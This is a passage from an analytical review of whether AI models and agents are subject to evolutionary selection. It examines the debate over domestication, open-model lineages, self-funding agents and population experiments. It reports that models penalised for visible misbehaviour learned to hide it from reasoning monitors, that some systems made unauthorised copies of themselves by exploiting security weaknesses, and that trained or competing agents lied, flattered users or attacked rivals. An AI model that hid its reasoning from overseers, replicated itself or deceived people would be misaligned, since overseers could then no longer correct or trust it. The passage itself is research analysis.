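The chess example supports him on motives, but it is weak evidence about control. A chess program can use its skill only for chess, whereas a model's skill at finding security holes directly affects whether people can contain it, whatever it wants. The biological contrast is also less clear than Müller and colleagues suggest. Garamszegi and colleagues note that some domesticated animals are still selected for cognitive abilities. Shepherds, for example, wanted clever sheepdogs and kept control of them. But the shepherds were much cleverer than their dogs,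 so we can learn little from sheepdogs about breeding for abilities greater than the breeder's.

In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) put more weight on a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it. If more useful systems need more freedom to act, buyers who choose usefulness also choose less control. This version of the argument doesn't require the system to want anything.

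Boudry's later answer, *What Does AI Want?*, again dealt mostly with motives. He argued that AI systems' narrow, programmed goals are quite unlike the drives of evolved animals. Even if he is right, buyers might still trade away control.

### Judging systems by what they do

Müller and colleagues also argued in July that people will inevitably judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by their outward behaviour, because nobody will understand their internal workings well enough. Tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in every 10,000 uses. A developer who tests it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then use the system a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

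Boudry accepted that this was probably true and carried some risk, but said that breeders had always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose plants and animals by appearance and behaviour, knowing nothing about genes. He and Friederich had already conceded that opaque AI systems could return engineering to this earlier stage, and had mentioned that bred potatoes sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

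His answer shows that breeding without understanding is normal, but not that it is safe. *Are AIs Like Animals?* gives two examples of what can go wrong. Breeders who selected silver foxes for friendliness also got foxes with greater cognitive abilities, which they had not selected for. The Irish Lumper potato gave large crops on poor soil, so farmers who judged it by its harvests had good reason to keep planting it until the blight of the 1840s, to which it had little resistance.

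The foxes' cognitive ability is a correlated trait, meaning it changes under selection only because it is linked to the trait that breeders choose. Similarly, a buyer who sees an AI system's results but not its internal workings may copy its habits along with the results. Punishing bad behaviour does not always help. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites work by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop it.

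### Deception without a deceiver

Müller and colleagues argue that deception is dangerous whether it evolves or emerges from training, because it gives a system leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to replicate. Boudry and Friederich had called one form of this worry circular, because a system that hides selfish aims in order to pass selection must already have them, so the hiding can't explain where they came from. For deception to evolve by natural selection, it would have to increase over many generations without designers effectively selecting against it. In his first essay, Boudry added that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models.

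Boudry later argued that language models only appear to deceive. In biology, deception means sending false information that helps the sender survive or reproduce. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings intends nothing, but its genes become more common if the markings work. He says a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on whether it misleads anyone.

This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that commercial and regulatory pressure makes AI systems sycophantic. Suppose a model wrongly tells users that their business plans are excellent. The users enjoy this and renew their subscriptions, and the developer uses their ratings to train the next model. The false information has helped the model's traits to spread, much as the markings help the moth's genes, though nobody intended to deceive. Retraining removes deception that developers notice and want to remove,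 but flattery may survive because customers reward it.

### The "Wuhan moment"

The April paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry thought the comparison overblown. The COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI systems from the start.

Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They agreed with him about the virus's history and said that AI may be only at the first steps. They had meant that all conceivable routes by which new diseases pass from animals to people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubted that anyone had known all the routes, and said measures such as banning markets that sell exotic animals would have reduced the risk without removing it. KVAB (2026),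 the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, had used the phrase in a press release on the paper to mean the accident itself, a moment when AI agents unintentionally endanger the world and people can't quickly stop them.

The comparison doesn't help much in judging how soon the danger might arrive. The virus's ancestry shows how dangerous traits arose in animals, but engineers can add abilities to software without waiting for mutations. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cited more direct evidence that the danger was close, from experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation.

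They also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objected that precaution can itself cause harm. For example, he said, Denmark and the UK suspended a COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots even though it prevented more clots than it caused. He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks, but doubted that technical experts on AI were also experts on what it means for a system to have goals.

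### Where the two sides agree

Neither side wants AI systems to reproduce without human control. Boudry and Friederich wrote that feral AI systems competing for computing time and money would be highly undesirable, and that many generations of such competition could produce systems that resist being switched off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. In his earlier essay, he thought it plausible that some such agents would eventually get loose through an accident or malice, and that attempts to destroy them would favour those best at evading destruction. According to Open Forum, Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely.

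Domestication is also not always a one-way process, according to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral.

The two sides expect different results from an escape. Boudry predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophic outcome. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. Müller and colleagues point out that people and AI systems depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. It would not have to be smarter than us to do this, just as the rabies virus needs no intelligence to manipulate its mammalian hosts.

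### When buyers pay for profit

The harder disagreement concerns ordinary commerce, where no AI system has escaped human control. Both sides define breeding by who controls reproduction, and Müller and colleagues add that breeders also set the standard of fitness. In a kennel, one person usually does both. In a market, people still make every copy, and a manager may decide which AI sales agent to renew. But competition pressures the manager to renew whichever one makes the most money, so nobody is entirely free to choose the standard.

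Boudry and Friederich list profit incentives, consumer satisfaction, regulations and safety protocols as standards that could be "orthogonal or antithetical" to those of blind selection, meaning that selection by these standards would either ignore selfish traits or work against them. This is plausible for safety protocols but much less so for profit, because money is itself a resource and can buy most of the others. The trading bots were fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, yet heavy reinvestment still spread when the owners copied the richest bots.

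In their historical examples, whether competition improves safety depends on who bears the danger. Flying became safer partly because airlines compete for passengers, who care about their own safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became very safe, but households don't choose their electricity by each reactor's safety record, so regulation must deserve much of the credit. A company that buys a sales agent with unnecessary access to other people's data bears only part of the risk, so it has less reason than an airline passenger to choose the safe option unless someone makes it pay for the rest.

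A simple model shows when breeding for profit would also breed resource gathering. Suppose AI agents vary in profit and in how much they gather beyond what their tasks need, and let r be the correlation between the two. Buyers keep the most profitable fifth of the agents and replace the rest with exact copies of them. If both traits follow bell curves, the agents they keep exceed the old average by 1.4 standard deviations in profit and by 1.4 × r standard deviations in gathering. With r at 0.3, average gathering rises by 0.42 standard deviations in the first round, even though buyers selected only for profit. If r is zero, average gathering stays the same, and if r is negative, it falls.

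Buyers could also mark agents down for gathering. Suppose they score each agent as

score = profit − λ × gathering

with both traits in standard deviations. The weight λ (lambda) is how much profit a buyer would give up to avoid one unit of gathering. Selection on this score increases gathering only if λ is less than r. With r at 0.3, buyers can therefore stop the increase if they will give up 0.3 standard deviations of profit for each standard deviation less of gathering. But they can mark down only what they see. If the gathering they observe has a correlation of 0.5 with the true amount, λ has to be at least 0.6.

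Hendrycks expects competition to make r high and λ low. Boudry expects customers, companies and regulators to penalise selfish behaviour heavily, and cites Will Rinehart's argument that commercial pressure has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. A market could therefore be a breeder in Boudry's sense and still favour resource gathering, depending on the values of r and λ, which neither side has measured.

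The weight buyers give to such traits may also change. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models a population in which people must spend effort to find out which systems deserve their support, while everyone shares the benefits of the better AI that results. If everyone benefits equally, people who skip the effort do better, and careful selection dies out. If careful people also gain something for themselves, their care can survive, but only if enough others are already careful. The model crudely represents customers by assuming that human behaviour spreads through reproductive success, but a company that could rely on its competitors to do the safety testing faces the same temptation.

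A defender of the domestication view could answer that agents bred for profit earn it for their owners. Dairy cows bred to give more milk also need more feed, but this isn't a concern as long as the farmer controls the supply. An AI agent with access to a bank account can buy more computing power itself. If owners judge their agents only by year-end profit, the purchases that raise profit will spread along with the agents that make them.

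In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to govern by. They want regulators to check each deployment for five properties: creating new instances autonomously, passing on prompts, memories or tools, producing variation, being under selection pressure, and having access to outside systems. They count engagement and market performance as selection pressures, along with survival and evasion, so a market would qualify even if every buyer were human. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model versions. Someone could estimate r by combining these records with accounts of what each version earned and acquired.

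## How far do today's AI systems meet the conditions for selection?

Part of the lineage record that Rana and Singh want already exists for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers share many of these models on Hugging Face, where a modified model's page often names the model it came from. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot with about three million recorded links between parent and child models. Companies keep most records of commercial agents private, so the evidence on those agents comes from individual cases.

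### Variation

Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models on its platform in 2025. The largest family descends from Qwen, a series of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. These figures may differ partly because of how derivatives are defined, since Hugging Face's March count was 113,000, or over 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen".

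Some of these derivatives differ little from their parents. The dataset *hf derivatives monthly* has a slightly smaller count of 134,553 Qwen derivatives and sorts them by type. About 70% are adapters, small files of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Another 21% are fine-tunes, which somebody has trained further on new data. About 7% are quantized versions, which store the same weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and these are close to plain copies.

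Developers can also merge models by combining their weights. According to *Model Merging* (2026), this works only if all the models are fine-tunes of the same base model, so a merge can combine traits from different branches of one model family but not from separate families. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that merges are much rarer than other kinds of derivative.

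Agents are even easier to vary, because nobody has to train a model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, keeps its identity, tool list and schedule in plain text files. Lahiri (2026), in *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, reports that OpenClaw works with models from several developers and that users have written 5,700 extra features for it. Those features form about 16 million possible pairs.

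There are many variants, but these counts don't show how much they differ in gathering resources. Laufer and colleagues tracked licences, languages and tasks because developers record them. There is no similar record of how much computing power or access a model tends to request.

### Inheritance

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights and keeps whatever the new training doesn't change. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents repeated fine-tuning as a family tree in which every model except the first has exactly one parent.

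Laufer and colleagues measured how closely children resemble their parents by comparing the descriptions that developers publish with each model. A child had a different licence from its parent in 15% of cases and a different task in 23%. Models in the same family were still much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which wouldn't happen if each child changed at random. Developers tend to change models in the same direction, replacing restrictive licences with permissive ones, sometimes perhaps in breach of the parent's terms, and narrowing many languages down to English.

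The Price equation places changes like these in the term for what happens between parent and successor, E(w × Δz), not in the covariance term, which represents selection. Permissive licences can spread this way even if the models that carry them leave no more descendants than other models. Similarly, if each generation of models gathered more resources than the last, the cause might be developers training their models to do longer and more ambitious tasks, rather than selection.

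A model's published description is an imperfect guide to its behaviour. A model derived from another may have a new licence but nearly the same weights, or it may have the same description but act quite differently.

Distillation passes on traits without copying weights. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, and the student picks up habits that show in those answers. If the teacher's answers often request more access than the task needs, the student may learn to do the same. Distillation can carry a habit from one model family to another, which merging can't. It also leaves gaps in the family trees. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, so a new model trained from scratch on a teacher's answers would have no recorded parent.

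People may copy an agent without copying the model it runs on. *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes OurArk, a system in which one agent's files serve as the template for the next. The system copies the code files and the exact versions of any software they depend on, writes in a new name and mission, records the parent, and rejects the descendant if it fails the tests it inherited. The model's weights stay with whichever service the agent calls. Descendants would inherit a habit written into the code almost exactly, but a habit that came from the model could disappear from every agent at once if their owners switched models.

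Memory files can also outlast the agent that wrote them. In the Station, a simulated research community described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), when an agent leaves, a new one running the same model replaces it. The new agent can start its own lineage or take over an existing one, along with its name, private notes and records. An agent called Noesis III, for example, can read everything Noesis I and Noesis II left behind.

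But a surviving file has no effect unless the successor acts on it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an AI agent managing a shop in San Francisco, forgot a staff policy it had written. If an agent can forget its own rules, its successors may well ignore some of what they inherit.

### Differential propagation

People copy some models far more than others. On Hugging Face, the 200 most popular models receive 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Interest in a model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a habit of gathering resources has little time to help a model spread.

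For closed models, the developer decides which weights to keep and build on, and customers' spending influences how many copies run. Many more people make these choices for open models. Independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. They include hobbyists and small groups who adapt and shrink other people's models, and so affect which models ordinary users can run. One community account, Unsloth, is now the third-largest source of derivative models, after Qwen and Google.

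Reports on open models have no common measure of success. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks downloads and derivatives. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, and found that fine-tuning had become concentrated on the models of five organisations. Download counts leave out private deployments and use through a developer's own service, as The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out. They also include repeated downloads of the same small models by automated software.

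The published counts allow a rough estimate of the Qwen family's growth advantage over Google's. Between the count in *hf derivatives monthly* and the one that Constellation Research quotes, Qwen derivatives rose from 134,553 to 151,448 and Google derivatives from 74,703 to 82,506. At 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, that increase took around three months. If both counts followed the same rules, Qwen's growth advantage was about 0.08 a year, and the ratio between the two families would take nearly nine years to double. This is differential propagation between two real families, but it is slow, and the counts don't show why developers prefer Qwen.

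One known user preference, for small models, works against heavy use of resources. Hugging Face reports that people download small models far more often than large ones, partly because small models cost less and run on ordinary hardware. Part of the gap exists because developers release more small models. Among the ten most popular models in each size range, the median model with one to nine billion parameters gets only about four times as many downloads as the median model with more than 100 billion.

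### Agents that pay their own way

In the trading-bot example, money led to more copies because the owners copied the richest bots. An agent could also turn money into copies itself, by earning money and spending it on computing power. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of progress towards this in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. At the first level, a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts and computing power, and can stop it by shutting down the process. At the second, the agent's expected revenue covers its running costs. At the third, it can also copy itself faster than others take the copies down. At the fourth, it can also rewrite its own strategies and code to keep going as conditions change. They found that today's agents typically depend on a human for resources, and that there is limited evidence that any could support itself for long.

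The best-known agents with budgets are at the first level. The company Andon Labs gave the agent Luna $100,000 to start the San Francisco shop, according to *World's first AI store manager*. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. By September the shop was losing money, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Andon Labs also signed the lease for a café in Stockholm and handed the café to another agent. The café has been more successful, if the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is right.

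The AI agent behind the blog samiopenlife reported spending $2,370 and earning $50 in 79 days. At that average cost, its earnings would have covered less than two days of operation. It kept running because its owner paid, and an earlier post on the blog describes a budget of $15 a day that the agent had no part in choosing.

Conway, an open-source project, is meant to remove the sponsor. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the software gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet to rent computers and pay for its use of AI models, with the aim that the agent earns enough to cover these costs. The project's founder, Sigil Wen, stated the rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Under that rule, the agent with the blog would have stopped within days unless somebody topped up its wallet. Wen himself, however, bought the servers for Conway's own cloud service. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post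 by Tiphis, one agent on that service reported paying for its own computing for more than 230 hours. This shows that the payments work, but not that the agent could have earned the money.

In Spore.fun, an experiment described in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), each agent has a cryptocurrency token. The agent can produce two "children" when the token's total market value passes a threshold, and it "dies" when the value falls too low. People holding the token vote on what the children will be like. Because the market value depends on what investors will pay, these rules favour agents that attract investors, whether or not the agents gather anything for themselves.

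*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulates agents that are simple server programs rather than language models. Each program shares videos, pays its own rent and copies itself when it has enough spare money. A person starts the first program and can later change all of them with a single update. With €10,000 and no income, the population grew to 33 programs and died out by day 153. In a second simulation with an unrealistically high income, between 40 and 80 programs were running for most of the 510 days.

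The programs differed in caution, which set how much money they kept in reserve after making a copy. While income was coming in, the less cautious ones made copies about 50% faster, so programs that spent sooner had an advantage over those that saved more. Even so, average caution dipped only slightly from 0.50 before rising to about 0.56 in the eighth generation, which few programs reached. The decline may have stopped partly because the code moved each copy's caution a fifth of the way back towards 0.50, much as the technician kept resetting the trading bots.

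Real agents seem to have very little income to spend on copies. x402, the most widely used system for payments by AI agents, recorded 136.7 million payments worth $44 million over 280 days on its main network. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 21% of the payments were fictitious, because the payer and recipient were the same or the money went round in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked accounts. Genuine outside demand was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The median seller in the system's main catalogue had earned $3.96 in total, counting only sellers that had ever received a payment.

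AI agents' ability to copy themselves has advanced further than their ability to pay for the computing power the copies need. Müller and colleagues cite an evaluation by Pan and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 evaluation in which language models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting security weaknesses. A lasting population would need computing power for every copy for as long as that copy ran.

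At present, an AI system's resources lead to more copies of it mainly through people, such as developers who spend a model's earnings on running more copies. Qu and colleagues think the first agents to copy themselves would probably share their income with their developers, which would give the developers a reason to want more of these agents.

### Can a system become a lineage?

Rana and Singh want their five properties to help regulators answer "Can this system become a lineage?" The properties apply to the whole system, including its tools and memory. One of their examples is Continual Harness, in which an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run.

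A made-up example shows how the test works. A software company rents shops a customer-service agent that answers questions, looks up orders and gives refunds of up to $50. The company tries two versions of the agent's prompt at a time and keeps the one that settles more complaints. OpenClaw, as Lahiri describes it, is a useful comparison.

| Property | Customer-service agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
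| Creates new instances autonomously | No. The company's software starts more copies at busy times, under rules that staff set | Not by default. A user installs each copy, although the agent can run code and call outside services |
| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Yes. Each version keeps most of the last one's prompt and tools | Yes, within one installation. Other installations get them only if somebody shares the files |
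| Has a source of variation | Yes. Staff rewrite the prompt | Yes. Users add features, and the agent can build tools and rewrite its own settings |
| Is under selection pressure | Yes. The company keeps the better version, and shops can cancel | Weakly. Users keep what they find useful, but most choices affect one installation |
| Has access to outside systems | Yes, but only to orders and refunds | Yes, including messages, email and other online services |

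Both systems lack the first property and have four others to at least some degree, but they differ in who controls each one. The company's staff write all the variants of the customer-service agent, choose between them and could delete them all. OpenClaw can change the files that govern its own behaviour, and nobody could recall every copy.

The customer-service agent is nevertheless under stronger selection. Its versions already form a lineage in the ordinary sense, and the company can roll out a winning prompt to every shop overnight. Suppose one version settles more complaints because it asks shops for access to all their customer records. The next update could spread that habit to every shop, whereas in one OpenClaw installation it would stay there until somebody shared the file.

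## What happened when researchers put populations of AI agents under selection?

Researchers have built small populations of AI agents to observe selection directly. The clearest case of selection for resource gathering comes from simulated creatures with tiny neural networks, which could reproduce only if they gathered enough resources. With language models, researchers have mostly studied other traits, and several of these experiments are described in evolutionary terms but involve no selection between generations.

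### Fines for mistakes and charges for length

Pilgrim and colleagues ran the cleanest test of blind selection on language models by building two arithmetic markets. Each market had twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different prompts, that solved problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other charged 1 unit per token of output and had no penalty for mistakes.

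When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five agents with the highest profit per round and had Claude reword its prompt for a new agent. The rewording instruction asked for variation and did not mention payment or performance, so Claude could not aim for prompts that would earn more. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times for 25 rounds. They also ran a neutral condition with no money, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen agents.

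| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain the direction of both changes. When mistakes cost 500 units, an agent needed to get 80% of its answers right to break even. The average agent lost about 215 units in the first round and gained about 70 in the last. When tokens cost money, an agent broke even at 100 tokens. The average agent lost 209 units in the first round and still lost 60 in the last, so there was still pressure towards shorter answers when the experiment ended.

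The neutral condition estimates how much the prompts change through rewording alone, which is one of the two terms in the Price equation. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in this condition. With only ten runs, this could be chance (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple tests), but Claude may also tend to reword prompts toward more careful work. If so, about half of the 57-point gain in the market with fines could have come from rewording rather than selection. The collapse in the other market is stronger evidence of selection, because any such tendency would have worked against it.

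Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. They don't attribute the fourth, a rise in token use in the market where mistakes cost money, because the final figure of 443 was not significantly higher than the neutral figure of 383. Tokens take computing power, so a significant rise would have been the closest the experiment came to showing selection for greater resource use.

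### Why accuracy fell when nobody priced it

Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off Claude's separate reasoning mode, so an agent had to use tokens to write out the steps of a long multiplication. The correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so the link came from the model rather than from either market. The charge removed agents that wrote a lot, and these were also the more accurate ones.

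Accuracy was therefore a correlated trait in this market, like the silver foxes' cognitive abilities when breeders selected for friendliness. The prompts show how accuracy changed without any instruction to be wrong. Late prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud".

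Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link they already knew to be strong, but the link between resource gathering and profit may be much weaker, or even negative.

In eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. The leading line held 93% of the final population on average in those ten runs, compared with 47% in runs with fines for mistakes and 32% in the neutral condition. But chance alone eliminated many lines. On average, only 6.7 of the twenty founding lines survived the neutral runs, so a fall in the number of lines is not enough to show that selection is at work.

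Pilgrim and colleagues present their results as a demonstration that selection can happen, and list its limits. They used one model and one kind of problem, and they adjusted the rewording instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. The agents never traded or communicated. The market also paid for wrong answers, so the collapse in accuracy is a better guide to work that customers can't or don't check than to work they do check.

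### Creatures that had to forage

Researchers in artificial life have studied self-copying programs like those in Tierra for decades. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, ran a modern version of this work with populations of more than 60,000. Each agent lived on a grid, and a small neural network with no memory turned what the agent sensed into an action. The agents had no reward or goal. To reproduce, an agent had to collect enough "biomass" to share with its offspring, which received a copy of its network with small random changes.

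One simulated world was a beach, with water on one side and land on the other. Agents that wandered ashore couldn't find their way back, died, and left their biomass on the land. In one run this went on until almost all the biomass was out of reach, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In another run the agents had a compass, and from about step 150,000 some began walking inland to eat and returning to the water. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach of biomass, and the population survived for the full two million steps. On grids of 256 by 256 squares or larger, these foraging trips evolved in every run with a compass.

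Aaron Walsman, who led the study, told John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that the better gatherers reproduce more and so spread their traits. This is selection for resource gathering itself, and it needed neither a reward nor a plan. But the researchers built a world in which creatures needed biomass to reproduce, so the study can't settle the disputed question of whether extra resources lead to extra copies in commercial AI. The creatures also had no task, so there was no required amount of resources for them to exceed.

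Selection does not favour every way of getting resources, even under such rules. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) started with 16,384 programs made of random bytes. Each program received 24 units of energy per round and used one for every instruction it ran. The programs met in pairs, and the one with more energy ran faster. A program could reproduce only by overwriting its partner's code with its own. It could also take energy from its partner, but a fifth of that energy was lost.

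Programs that copied themselves soon appeared, and stealing became rare. Theft drained the energy that both programs needed to run, so thieves often ran too slowly to finish copying themselves. Programs that left their partners' energy alone built up reserves over many rounds, and one of them was fast enough to overwrite a thief in the middle of a theft. Competition in this world therefore favoured programs that had energy but selected against stealing it, although the successful programs still reproduced by erasing their neighbours.

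Waste was only part of the reason. When Jha and colleagues let thieves keep anywhere from 25% to 95% of the energy they stole, thieves made up about a fifth of the population across that range. In a simpler model, thieves took over when a program's energy after an encounter determined whether it reproduced, but died out when its energy before the encounter did.

### Copying the richest agents

Two experiments with language models used wealth to decide which agents survived, as the owners of the trading bots did. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step. Any reward for the task goes to the agent whose step earned it, and later bids pass some of the value back to the agents whose earlier steps led to it. Agents also pay rent. The system removes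 those whose wealth falls below zero and makes altered copies of the richest.

In its best run on a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% correct, while a single agent running the same model without the limit scored 51.9%. The average over all runs was 43.9%, so the population usually did worse than the single agent. It did better on a test of financial research, averaging 52.5% against 45.0% for a single agent. When Qi and colleagues stopped the system from copying rich agents, that average dropped to 33.5%, which is good evidence that selection by wealth contributed to the result. However, a language model wrote the changes to the prompts and could try to correct an agent's failures, so the changes were not blind.

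The agents' wealth was more like a score than a resource. Each agent's bid was fixed when it joined, so it could not use its wealth to outbid others or buy anything else. Access to tools was a real resource, but selection favored agents with fewer tools. Qi and colleagues added an agent that could use all the tools in the financial test to a population of specialists with one tool each. The generalist's line briefly grew, then shrank back to a single agent, while the lines of two specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had filled up with broad instructions, and the specialists did their narrow jobs better.

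An earlier experiment selected on resources even more directly. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game, each starting with 10 units. In every round, half the agents could give some of their units to a partner, who received double the amount. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived and six new ones replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the process ran for ten generations.

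Selection made populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet more generous. It could have favored meanness, since an agent that gives nothing to generous partners will probably finish among the richest. But these agents developed increasingly elaborate ways of withholding gifts from those who hadn't given to others, which removed the advantage of being mean. Generosity increased little in populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash, while populations of GPT-4o became less trusting over the generations and gave less.

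The GPT-4o result is weak evidence of selection for holding on to resources. Vallinder and Hughes told the agents to finish with as many units as possible and that the best half would survive, so the agents could have reasoned from these instructions that they should give less. Pilgrim and colleagues also point out that the experiment had no neutral condition. GPT-4o might write warier strategies each time it reads old ones, regardless of which agents survive.

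None of these three experiments with language models has shown selection for resource gathering itself. In all of them, an agent's survival depended on what it had accumulated, but none offered agents money, computing power or access beyond what the task required and then checked whether those that took it left more successors.

### Training and rewriting to win

Competition can change a single agent without any population evolving. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, for example, a model wrote two pitches, and twenty simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular pitch. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the customers' thoughts.

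The trained models usually won more often, and in 18 of 20 comparisons they also produced more of the harmful content that El and Zou looked for. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After training with the customers' thoughts, Qwen won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices.

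Misrepresentation and disinformation did not always rise with competitive success. Qwen, when trained only on popular pitches, barely improved at sales, winning 50.1% of contests, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of its pitches. Llama won more often on social media while its disinformation fell. Some of the harm may therefore be a side effect of retraining a model on its own writing. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help settle this, as the neutral condition did for Pilgrim and colleagues.

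In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents competed for a contract from a client played by another model. Each agent had a private description of what it could really do. After one session, an agent reflected on how it had gone and rewrote its own instructions. When GPT-5 was given no instructions for or against lying, its win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%.

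Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once a population has adopted it. Their experiment can't support that claim, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no agent was a copy of a more successful one. The agents were also deceptive from the start. GPT-5 made at least one false statement in 94% of sessions before it rewrote anything. Agents in this setting can reason about what worked and so learn to win by lying more skilfully. Such reasoning would let a habit appear far sooner than blind selection could, but whether the habit spread would still depend on which agents were copied.

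### Agents facing scarcity

Other researchers have put language models in worlds where resources run out. These experiments test how agents respond to scarcity, so they are more relevant to instrumental convergence than to selection.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid with energy to collect. They told the agents that an agent without energy would die but gave them no goal, and the agents foraged anyway. Once food was plentiful, agents running GPT-4.1-mini tended to settle down, while those running GPT-4o kept exploring.

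In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials and both Gemini models did so in half, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. Telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game cut its attack rate to 17%. A fixed drive to survive should not depend so much on one sentence, and Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned this behavior from human writing.

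Agents in this world could reproduce, and a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially. But all the agents ran on the same instructions, so there were no inherited differences in instructions for selection to act on.

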